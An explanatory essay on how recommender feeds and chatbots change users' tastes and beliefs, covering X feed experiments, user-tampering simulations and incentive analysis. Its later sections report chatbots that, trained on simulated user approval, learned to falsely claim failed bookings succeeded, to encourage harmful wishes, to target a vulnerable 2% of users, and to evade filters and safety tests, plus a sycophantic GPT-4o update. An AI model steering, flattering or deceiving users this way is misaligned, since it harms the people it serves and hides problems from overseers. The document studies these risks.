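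Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which is X's default. Random assignment turned the algorithm on for about half of the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed and off for about half of the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed, so the study tested the effects of both changes.

Turning the algorithm on moved an index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. A standard deviation measures how far people's scores spread around the average. If the scores follow a bell curve, a shift of this size would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

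About 25% of users who switched to the algorithmic feed thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively, and gave somewhat higher priority to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. The changes appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, although Gauthier and colleagues caution that the sample was too small to compare such groups reliably.

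Party identification did not change, and neither did affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other.

Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The index of attitudes changed by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. This half of the experiment had three times as many participants as the other, and its margin of error is small enough to rule out a liberal shift as large as the conservative shift produced by turning the algorithm on.

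To see what the algorithm was promoting, the team asked some participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts made up 17% of the algorithmic feed and 15% of the chronological one. Posts by political activists made up 27% and 22%, and posts by news organisations 11% and 27%. The political tilt was modest and much smaller than the drop in news, which Milli and colleagues had also found in their audit.

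The experiment doesn't show why the algorithm favoured conservative posts or whether anyone at X wanted it to. Musk owned the company by then, but Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content years before he bought it.

### Why turning it off changed so little

Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm changes whom people follow. Suppose a man who has always used the chronological feed switches to the algorithmic one. It shows him a post by a conservative activist he has never heard of, and he likes it enough to follow her. If he goes back to the chronological feed, he will still see her posts, because that feed shows the accounts he follows.

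The team checked this against the accounts that 2,387 participants followed. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm ended up following more conservative accounts, particularly conservative activists, but no more liberal accounts or news outlets than before. Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on the kinds of accounts people followed.

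The team then compared what people's chronological feeds would contain at the end of the experiment. Among people who started without the algorithm and then spent the seven weeks on it, the share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher, a 60% increase. This estimate comes from the small number who ran the browser extension, so its size is uncertain. But the team found no such difference before the experiment began, as one would expect if the new follows caused it.

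These follows may not explain the whole asymmetry. Of those who switched to the algorithm, 11.7% followed any of the conservative accounts the team tracked, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Roughly four extra people in every hundred seem a small group to sustain a change in average opinion, unless many others also followed more of the accounts they already liked.

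The experiment also didn't turn the algorithm on and then off again for the same people. The "off" group had been using the algorithmic feed before the study. Compared with them, the people who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more likely to have been to college and more likely to use X for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for these differences and the asymmetry remained, but they acknowledge that they can't adjust for traits they didn't measure, such as a desire for control. Someone who chose to avoid an algorithm may react to it differently from someone who never changed the default.

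### Facebook, YouTube and a second experiment on X

Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta during the 2020 American election to move large groups of Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months. People spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

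The result from Guess and colleagues doesn't rule out that feed algorithms affect political views, though many people took it as evidence that they don't. The experiment only turned the algorithm off, and doing so on X didn't change political views either. If years of recommendations had already changed whom users followed and what they thought, three months of chronological order might not have changed them back.

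Experiments in which people leave a platform fit this explanation, because those who leave also stop seeing the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less politically polarised. In another, deactivation during the 2020 election appeared to reduce support for Trump, though the effect fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

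The YouTube experiments are harder to compare because they were so short. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four of them, with nearly 9,000 participants in total. The researchers built an imitation of YouTube's interface and gave some people more partisan recommendations than others. These had no detectable polarising effect on people's attitudes. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to an account from the University of Pennsylvania. That is long enough to test whether a single run of slanted videos changes minds, but not whether months of them do. The imitation site also left participants with no subscriptions that could affect what they watched later.

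A third group of researchers changed X's feed without X's help. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes their ten-day experiment during the 2024 presidential campaign. They used a language model to find posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, then moved these posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 participants without removing any. According to Northeastern University, one of the researchers said that users couldn't notice the change. People who saw more of the posts felt about 2 points colder towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw fewer felt about 2 points warmer.

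| Experiment | Change to the feed | Participants and length | Effect on political views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Algorithm turned off | Large groups on both platforms, three months | None detected |
| Liu and colleagues, imitation of YouTube | More partisan recommendations | Nearly 9,000, about 23 minutes | No polarising effect detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X, 2023 | Algorithm turned on | 1,206, seven weeks | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative, no change in polarisation |
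| Gauthier and colleagues, X, 2023 | Algorithm turned off | 3,759, seven weeks | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X, 2024 | Hostile posts moved up or down | 1,256, ten days | About 2 points colder or warmer towards the other party |

The two X experiments seem to conflict, since seven weeks of the complete algorithm did not change affective polarisation but ten days of reranking did. The results probably differ because the researchers altered different things. Piccardi and colleagues isolated hostile posts and then measured hostility. Someone who turns on X's algorithm sees more posts from activists, but also more entertainment and less news, and the effects of these changes may partly cancel out. The platform had also changed between the summer of 2023 and the 2024 campaign.

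The results also depend on what the researchers asked about. People may stay loyal to a party for decades, but their opinion of a recent criminal investigation is newer and probably easier to change. Gauthier and colleagues found changes in views on current events and policy priorities, so a study that asked only about parties could have missed these changes.

The results are compatible if feeds change some opinions slowly, mostly on current issues, and in a direction that depends on what the platform promotes. This explanation fits everything in the table, but it depends heavily on one half of one experiment. That half found that turning the algorithm on changes political attitudes, and it tested 1,206 people on one platform during one summer. Nobody has run the equivalent test on Facebook or Instagram, which would require finding people who had not already spent years with the algorithm.

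### Which results show a preference shift

A change in preference should also affect what people choose outside the app that caused it. The Netflix and sleep-reminder results can't show whether this happened, because all the data come from inside an app whose options had changed. The same is true of the experiments on variety. They confirm that recommenders change what people watch and buy, and show that a small change in ranking can have a large effect.

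The experiments with predicted ratings come closer to showing a change in taste, because they measured how people judged the same programme or song. A prediction can change that judgement, and its effect on willingness to pay suggests that it changes more than the ratings people give. I would still call this a momentary change in a stated preference, since the experiments don't show that it lasts.

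It is harder to tell whether a change in habit is a change in preference. Economists usually model it as one, because past use makes present use more appealing, but people can also act out of habit without wanting anything new. Allcott and colleagues' participants still used their apps less after the payments ended, which fits either explanation. The limits that people set for themselves suggest that habit led many of them to use the apps more than they wanted to.

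Turning on X's algorithm produced the strongest candidate for a preference shift. Participants ranked policy areas by priority in a YouGov survey rather than on X, and what someone wants the government to deal with first is a preference in the ordinary sense. But a change of belief could explain the result. After seven weeks of posts about crime, someone may think crime is more common than they had supposed and therefore want more done about it, without any change in their values. Participants also took the survey while they were still on their assigned feeds, so the results don't show whether their new priorities would have lasted after the posts stopped.

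Participants in Piccardi and colleagues' study changed their attitude toward the other party, but by only 2 points on a 100-point scale and over only ten days.

The new follows on X are a change in behaviour, but they may matter more in the long run than any of the survey answers, because they still determine what a person sees after the ranking is turned off. The users also chose these follows themselves, as the man on the chronological feed did after the algorithm showed him the activist's post.

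## How a recommender can learn to change its users

In an experiment on X, people who switched to the algorithmic feed ended up with somewhat different political priorities, but the experiment doesn't show how the software came to choose posts with that effect. A recommender can change people without taking the future into account. If a woman clicks on gossip, the recommender shows her more of it, she comes to like it more, and she keeps clicking, so her taste drifts. A recommender trained on long-run engagement could also learn to steer her taste by showing her things she doesn't yet like, because people who see enough of them become easier to please. Neither drift nor steering requires anyone to intend it, but a remedy for steering may not reduce drift.

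### How tastes drift towards whatever a feed repeats

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, describe drift with a simple rule. A user's taste p and an item q are lists of numbers, both scaled to length 1, and the dot product p · q measures how much she likes the item. After she consumes it, her taste becomes

p + η (p · q) q

and the model rescales the result to length 1. The positive number η sets how strongly one item affects her. If she likes the item, p · q is positive and her taste moves towards it. If she dislikes it, her taste moves away.

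Suppose the only features are cooking and gossip, and her taste is 0.8 for cooking and 0.6 for gossip. The app shows her a clip that is pure gossip, and η is 0.5. Her gossip score rises to 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 while her cooking score stays at 0.8. After rescaling, gossip is 0.75 and cooking is 0.66, so she now prefers gossip. After three such clips, gossip is 0.93 and cooking is 0.37. An η of 0.5 makes this change unrealistically fast, but a smaller value would produce the same shift over more clips.

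Dean and Morgenstern prove that, in their model, if a recommender keeps showing a user one item she liked even slightly at the start, her taste converges on it. The recommender can therefore soon get high ratings just by finding something she mildly likes and repeating it, even if the item suited her poorly at first.

The model leaves out boredom, which the paper acknowledges works in the opposite direction. The lists also have a fixed length, so a growing taste for gossip must reduce the user's taste for cooking, whereas a real person can come to like gossip and still like recipes.

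Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues studied similar loops in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019). Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, cite that work as early evidence that algorithmic reinforcement narrows what people see. Their simulation adds regular retraining, so purchases made from a recommender's recommendations become training data for its next version. They started from five years of records for 2,191 Amazon customers. Some recommenders made customers' purchases more alike over time, while others preserved the differences, so the outcome depends on the recommender as well as on the loop. But the simulated customers choose by popularity and purchase history, with no separate variable for taste, so the simulation can show that purchases converge but not that preferences do.

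### Two genres over ten steps

A recommender can learn to steer its users only if it counts their later responses as well as the immediate one. In an example with invented numbers, an app shows a woman one clip at a time and earns a point whenever she watches. Her probability of watching a genre A clip stays at 0.6. Her probability of watching a genre B clip starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.1 each time the app shows her one, up to 0.9.

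A myopic system always shows A because the next clip from A has 0.6 expected views and the next from B has 0.5. A long-horizon system compares total expected views over many clips. Ten clips from B produce 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 6 × 0.9 = 8.0 expected views, while ten from A produce 6.0, so it shows B.

| Number of clips | Expected views, always A | Expected views, always B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
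| 3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 8.0 |

The reward counts only views, not changes in the user. B earns a higher total only because showing it changes her, and a system that learns by trial and error can learn from the totals to show B, without any representation of what a taste is. The totals also can't show whether the change is bad for her. B might be opera that she is delighted to have discovered, or gossip that she wishes she had never started watching.

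B can win even when later clips count for much less than earlier ones. Designers of reinforcement learning systems often give each step less weight than the one before. If the clips never end and each counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, B wins once that fraction exceeds about 0.52.

A myopic system can also end up showing her B. Suppose it occasionally shows a random genre to collect data. If two of these random clips are from B, her probability of watching B rises to 0.7, and the system then keeps showing B because it is the better choice at each step. Her taste ends up the same under both systems, but the myopic system showed her the first two clips by chance, while the long-horizon system showed them because its training had rewarded what came afterwards.

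### Causal influence diagrams

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use causal influence diagrams to look for such incentives before anyone builds the system. These diagrams show the system's decision, its reward and the relevant factors in between, with arrows that run from causes to effects and never form a loop. In a diagram of a news feed, one arrow runs directly from the posts to the user's clicks. Another runs from the posts to her opinions, and a third from her opinions to her clicks.

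The system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it could gain or lose reward through its influence on that variable alone. Leaving out the information that the system has when it decides, the condition is that for every optimal policy

E[U<sub>X<sub>d</sub></sub>] ≠ E[U]

U is the total reward, X is the variable (such as a user's opinions), and d is another decision the system could have made. U<sub>X<sub>d</sub></sub> is the total reward if X took the value it would have had under d while everything else stayed the same.

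In the two-genre example, the best plan over ten steps is always to show B, which gives a total reward of 8.0. If the app showed her B ten times but her taste for B stayed as it would have been had the app always shown A, she would watch each clip with probability 0.5, for a total of 5.0. Because the totals differ, the app has an incentive to influence her taste for B. A system that counts only one clip has no such incentive, because her taste after that clip can't affect the reward.

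Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through the variable to the reward. A designer can check this without knowing any of the numbers. But the diagram doesn't show how strong the incentive is. It would be zero, for example, if B stayed at 0.5 however often the app showed it. The test also leaves out side effects, so it won't detect drift.

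A system with an incentive to change its users may still not learn to do so. It may lack the data or training, or it may settle on a strategy that is merely good enough, as Carroll and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper on manipulation. For example, a system that tries B once, gets a worse result than with A and never tries B again would miss two of the eight available views.

A system can also behave manipulatively without an incentive to do so. Carroll and colleagues note that a system with random settings could, by extreme luck, behave as manipulatively as possible. Drift is a more realistic example. They still expect training incentives to account for a significant portion of the manipulative behaviour that systems learn in practice. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) separates incentives from intention, which concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy and needs its own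 tests.

### When a myopic system stops being myopic

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, examine cases in which an incentive exists but training hides it from the system. They call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* if the system would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the system does behave that way. In the two-genre example, a myopic feed's incentive to show B is present but hidden.

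They then built a small game to test whether hidden incentives stay hidden. In each round a learner either cooperates or defects. Defecting earns half a point more now but loses a full point in the next round. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 points a round, and one that always defects averages −0.5, but a myopic learner should still defect because the next round doesn't count. Like showing B, cooperating gives up some reward now for more later. If a supposedly myopic learner mostly cooperates, its training has revealed an incentive the designers meant to hide.

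Simple myopic learners almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners at once, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and slightly alters all the learners' settings. Many learners then cooperated, although nobody had changed the reward or lengthened any learner's time horizon. Those that happened to cooperate scored better over time, so the outer loop copied them. Larger populations and more frequent copying made this unwanted cooperation more common.

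Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, also failed, even without an outer loop. With no weight on future rewards, it still cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The learner usually repeated its last action, so it mostly cooperated after cooperating, which earned 0, and defected after defecting, which earned −0.5. It estimated that cooperating was about as good as defecting. Giving future rewards no weight therefore does not guarantee a myopic system.

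Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where showing a user an article in the top position increased her interest in its topic, whether or not she clicked. Users who liked what they saw came back more often. With the outer loop, the recommender's predictions improved faster, and users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. The outer loop increased these changes only among recommenders that predicted clicks with more than 60% accuracy, and reduced them below that level. Because the researchers built the feedback into the site, the experiment shows that an outer loop can amplify it but doesn't show that it exists among real readers.

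Companies also run an outer loop when they A/B test systems and keep the one that does best. Suppose an app tests two myopic systems on people like the woman in the two-genre example. One never shows B, while the other shows every new user two clips from B and then whichever genre she is more likely to watch. After two steps the first system leads by 1.2 views to 1.1, but after ten steps the second leads by 8.0 to 6.0. A company that waits ten steps will keep the second, and so select for a change in users' tastes even though neither system looks ahead. Longer tests can catch harms that a two-week test misses, but they also favor systems that change tastes this way if the company judges the results by views.

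### User tampering

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) named steering by a long-horizon system "user tampering". They begin with two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The platform has identical records for both, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. An accurate diagram therefore needs a hidden variable for what each user cares about. Because reading can change what people care about, the diagram has arrows from recommendations to this variable and from the variable to later clicks.

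Kasirzadeh and Evans call tampering learnable if the system could raise its reward by affecting the hidden variable. A system exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on users' interests.

In their simulation, a recommender recommends 30 posts to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user begins with a 0.4 probability of clicking on left-wing posts, 0.1 for centrist posts and 0.1 for right-wing posts. Seeing posts from the opposing side makes partisan users more likely to click on posts from their own, up to a probability of 0.75. This rule simplifies an effect that Bail and colleagues reported among social media users in 2018.

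The recommender learned a strategy with recognisable phases. It showed left-wing users left-wing and centrist posts for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed their politics. It then showed them mostly right-wing posts, although they rarely clicked on these. In the second half it switched to left-wing posts, which they were now more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The simulation made centrists immune to this effect, and the recommender just showed them what they already liked. The same phases appeared with simulated users it had not been trained on.

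A rough calculation shows how this could increase total clicks. Showing a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 expected clicks (0.4 − 0.1). If seven right-wing posts were enough to raise the user's probability of clicking left-wing posts to 0.75, the recommender would lose 2.1 expected clicks on those seven, then gain 15 × 0.35 = 5.25 over the next fifteen left-wing posts.

Yet a much cruder method earned about as much. It recommended at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find the result more worrying for this reason, because training kept arriving at the tampering strategy when a safer one was available. The comparison also suggests that a platform could give up tampering and lose little by it, at least in this simulation. The cruder method would still have polarised some users by accident, since about a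 third of its random posts would have come from the opposing side.

The simulation shows that a standard learning method can find and use a polarising effect that the researchers built into it. The effect may be weaker or absent in real users, who can also close the app when their feed fills up with posts they dislike. Kasirzadeh and Evans rewarded only clicks, whereas Sparr's master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), used rewards designed to shift simulated users' political beliefs.

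### Measuring the distance from safe shifts

In their 2022 simulation, Carroll and colleagues tried to measure how far a recommender shifts people's preferences from what they would otherwise have become. They chose some changes that seem unlikely to be harmful, which they call safe shifts, rather than trying to define a good change in taste. They treated large departures from these safe shifts as a reason to investigate. One safe shift is no change at all, and another is the natural preference shift, the change that would occur if the user received random recommendations.

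The distance between a recommender's effect and a safe shift is

D = Σ<sub>t</sub> E[x<sub>t</sub> · u<sub>t</sub> − x<sub>t</sub> · u<sub>t</sub><sup>safe</sup>]

Here x<sub>t</sub> is the item the user chose at step t, u<sub>t</sub> is her taste at that step, and u<sub>t</sub><sup>safe</sup> is what her taste would have been under the safe shift. If she values a clip at 0.9 now but would have valued it at 0.5 after a random feed, the clip adds 0.4 to the distance. The measure therefore ignores changes in taste that don't affect how much she values the items she chose.

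Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose choices were more predictable when they had certain tastes, which made them easier to satisfy. They trained one myopic recommender and two long-horizon ones. The second long-horizon recommender earned extra reward for items that the user would have valued with her original tastes and with her natural ones. The table gives the average score for each user's whole sequence of choices.

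| Value of the chosen items | Myopic | Long-horizon | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the tastes the user ended up with at each step | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| With her original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| With her natural tastes | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon system drove users towards a single region of taste, and the myopic system pushed them the same way less strongly. The distance from natural shifts, found by subtracting the third row from the first, was 8.58 for the long-horizon system, 3.70 for the myopic one and 0.71 for the penalised one. The summed scores differ much less. The long-horizon policy scored 35% worse than the myopic one, which scored 40% worse than the penalised one, but these percentages mix engagement with safety because each sum includes the value of the items to the user's current tastes.

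In the table, the penalty lowers engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, below even the myopic system's. Carroll and colleagues call this decrease slight, but few companies would consider a drop of about 30% slight.

A real platform can't see its users' tastes, so the team also trained a model to infer them from 7,500 simulated histories of ten choices each. The model correctly ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one, but it estimated that the unpenalised system's choices would be worth 2.05 to users with their natural tastes, when the true figure was −1.09. A company relying on such a model could pick the safer of two systems and still think the other was fairly harmless.

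Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change people, and acknowledge that real settings may differ. Their result, like those of Krueger and of Kasirzadeh and Evans, is early and comes from a small simulation. Barlacchi and colleagues' more recent simulation uses real purchase records and regular retraining, but it doesn't model tastes, so it can't test whether a recommender changes them.

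### Have real platforms done this?

Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that YouTube, Meta and others had led notable work on reinforcement learning for recommenders, which had significantly improved real-world performance. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that Facebook had begun to integrate such systems, and cite two of its papers. One describes a general platform for reinforcement learning and the other concerns how often to deliver products to users, so neither is direct evidence about how Facebook chooses posts for its feed. X's published ranking model learns from immediate responses. Even with long-horizon training, the length of the horizon matters, because a system trained on total clicks in a ten-minute session has much less opportunity to benefit from a change in a user's tastes than one trained on return visits over six months.

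The main objection to this line of research is that nobody has shown a deployed recommender steering its users' tastes in this way. Carroll and colleagues concede that the extent of undesirable influence in practice has yet to be measured. The shift in political priorities on X isn't proof of such steering, because a system that considered only the next response could have produced it.

One reply is that outsiders have had little chance to find out. In the 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues point out that researchers can hardly monitor a deployed recommender without its owner's permission, which owners rarely give for research that might embarrass them. This could explain why evidence is missing, but it doesn't show that steering happens. The outer loop is a stronger reply because it doesn't require a long-horizon system. If a company keeps whichever version brings more people back after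 several months, it may select versions that change users' tastes, even if every model it trains is myopic.

A platform could look for steering in its own logs. In the two-genre system, the first clip is a sign of it, because the system shows B although A is more likely to get a view. A recommender would deserve investigation if it kept showing people items it predicted they would ignore, and those people later responded more to related items. This pattern isn't proof of steering, because systems also show unpromising items to learn about a user. But that explanation becomes less plausible once the system can predict the user's responses well. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, most of the unpopular posts came after the recommender had already inferred the user's politics.

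### Removing the incentive

The simplest remedy is to make the system myopic, which stops the deliberate sacrifice in the two-genre example but doesn't prevent drift. An outer loop can also undo the myopia. Krueger and colleagues tried to protect myopic learners by rotating them among separate copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from its own earlier sacrifices. This mostly worked in the small game, although learners in one arrangement still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It failed on the simulated news site.

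Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original tastes, instead of the clicks she makes. In the two-genre example, that model would keep B at 0.5 however often the app showed it. Ten clips from B would earn 5.0 and ten from A would earn 6.0, so a long-horizon system would choose A. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that tastes also change for reasons unrelated to the feed. Someone who became interested in politics on her own would go on seeing little of it, because the model would be out of date. If the company updated the model from her recent clicks, those clicks would partly reflect the feed's effect on her tastes.

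*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalises this idea. It calls a part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what state that part should be in and a system could easily exploit it. A person's political beliefs are one example. The method calculates the reward as though the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default action. The system can still earn reward by offering things the user likes, but gains nothing by changing what she likes.

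Someone has to choose the default, the feed that represents her life without interference, and the result depends on that choice. If the default is to show A, her taste for B stays at 0.5 in the calculation and the system shows A. If the default alternates between the genres, starting with B, her taste for B rises in the calculation to 0.7 by the fourth step, and the system has an incentive to show B.

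Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their system may still affect users systematically as a side effect. Their method is safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that influence not aimed at it is unlikely to do harm, even if targeted influence could. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable but can't prove it, and the seven-week experiment on X gives some reason for doubt. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, tastes aren't stable, because recommending an item repeatedly changes them. Farquhar and colleagues also note that experiments generally can't measure the effects their method needs once these extend beyond a single step, so a platform would have to rely on a model of its users.

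### Limiting the change or asking about it

Penalties like those of Carroll and colleagues address drift as well as steering, because they apply to any departure from the safe shifts, whatever its cause. Dean and Morgenstern similarly propose rewarding a recommender for keeping a user's taste close to where it started. They show that with a varied enough set of items, the recommender can mix them so that their effects on her taste roughly cancel out. To do this, it must first learn her taste, and every recommendation it makes to do so also changes it a little.

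But a penalty on changing users' preferences discourages welcome changes as well as unwelcome ones. If someone joined a music service to acquire a taste for opera, the service would work against her unless a random selection of music happened to lead her there. Krueger and colleagues similarly think it is often better for a system to have no incentive to change people's preferences than to have an incentive to preserve them, because good arguments and evidence should be able to change minds.

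Ashton and Franklin would tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones by learning the user's meta-preferences. They propose that a recommender predict how an item would change someone's preferences and get her consent before showing it. They model this on film classification, which warns people about a film's content before they watch. They also suggest that a recommender tell users what it has inferred about them, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, so that they can correct it.

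Consent depends on the same predictions that Carroll and colleagues' model got wrong for the unpenalised system. A single clip changes a user's preferences so little that asking about each one would be pointless, so it would make more sense to ask about a whole course of recommendations, such as a month of genre B. Consent would also mean little if the recommender had already shaped the user's meta-preferences. Ashton and Franklin expect these to be more stable than ordinary preferences, but they leave open how easily a recommender could change them. Before the month begins, the woman can't know what it is like to enjoy B, and by the end the recommendations may have influenced her answer.

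## How chatbots learn to please and persuade

A chatbot writes its own replies, whereas a recommender chooses among posts and clips that other people made. Training on people's reactions can therefore change a chatbot's tone, its arguments and which facts it leaves out. Training can also reward it for influencing users, as it can with a feed, because users the chatbot has won over tend to rate it more highly.

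### What a rating rewards

A chatbot starts as a language model that learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, then trains the model to imitate good answers by people or other models, and afterward uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. Each answer's score combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

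Some ratings come from paid raters and others from users who tap a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Both kinds usually record what someone thought of an answer soon after reading it. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about her plan to leave her job and open a bakery. The chatbot could frankly tell her that she would need to sell 400 loaves a day to pay the rent, or it could flatter her by praising her courage. With invented numbers, the frank answer scores 0.8 and the flattering answer 0.6 on a signal for accuracy and usefulness, but they score 0.5 and 0.9 on the thumbs signal.

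If the thumbs signal counts for a fifth of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If it counts for two fifths, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, and training makes flattery more likely. This is an example of learned optimisation, in which training finds behaviour that scores well, even if nobody specified it. Here the result is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic answers as exploiting the quirks of the people who judge them instead of improving.

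Raters can also reward false confidence. A rater who can't test a piece of code may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hedged correct one. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead raters on factual and coding questions. It also cites studies showing that language models tend to confirm users' beliefs. It is unclear how much of that tendency comes from training on ratings and how much from the text the models first learned from.

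### Training on simulated users' approval

Williams and colleagues studied what could happen if a company trained a chatbot directly on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been safety-trained, and used other language models to simulate the users and rate its replies. They trained the chatbot to write more replies like those rated well and fewer like those rated badly, then repeated the process with the new version. Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, suits this kind of data because it doesn't require comparisons between two answers to the same question.

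They tested four kinds of conversation:

| Conversation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish, and sometimes to advise on carrying it out |
| Booking a trip | No mention that the booking had failed | To say it had succeeded, or to cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the dangers, so that more users went ahead |
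| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model had behaved well except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued. Models in another family, Gemma-2, including one with 27 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), also learned to give harmful replies.

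These conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so the chatbot did not need a long horizon to learn this behaviour. The recommender in the two-genre example has to wait several clips before it benefits from changing a user's taste, but a chatbot can benefit immediately because the user rates it just after its reply has influenced her. The team also tried horizons of up to ten steps but saw no significant increase in harm, which they attribute to unstable training at that length.

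### The vulnerable two per cent

At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic, particularly for therapy, where many people would rate a hard truth more highly. They therefore made most users independent people who disliked harmful encouragement, and the rest gullible or overdependent people who liked it. Each conversation began with background that hinted at which kind of person the user was.

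Even when the minority was 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. It treated two users differently when their descriptions differed only in the user's character. The targeting also appeared when the descriptions didn't say that anyone was gullible.

A company might not notice that its chatbot is harming a small group of vulnerable users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that most users approve of 80% of honest replies and 20% of harmful ones, while the vulnerable 2% approve of 20% of honest replies and 80% of harmful ones. A chatbot that is honest with everyone wins approval 78.8% of the time (0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.2). One that gives harmful replies only to the vulnerable users wins approval 80% of the time, so a manager who looks only at the average would see a slight improvement.

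### Safeguards that failed

Williams and colleagues first mixed standard safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a company that relied on those tests could have concluded that the problem was solved. Even without the safety examples, the version that targeted 2% of users scored about the same on the tests as the original model.

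The team then used another language model to find harmful conversations and remove them from the training data, which often helped. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. The filter was worse at catching this because such questions resemble ordinary concern. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

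The team also had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied. The chatbot almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, and often considered deceiving the user for the user's own benefit. Williams and colleagues do not treat this as proof of intent, because the reasoning a model writes may not be what produced its answer.

The chatbot in these experiments learned its harmful behaviour. The researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, but they did not tell the chatbot to lie about a booking. Because no real users took part and the 2% figure is an assumption about how many people would reward harm, the experiments show only what training on such ratings can do. Wen and colleagues found similar effects with real raters, which makes the result more credible, though their tasks had lower stakes.

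### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A related problem affected real users after OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

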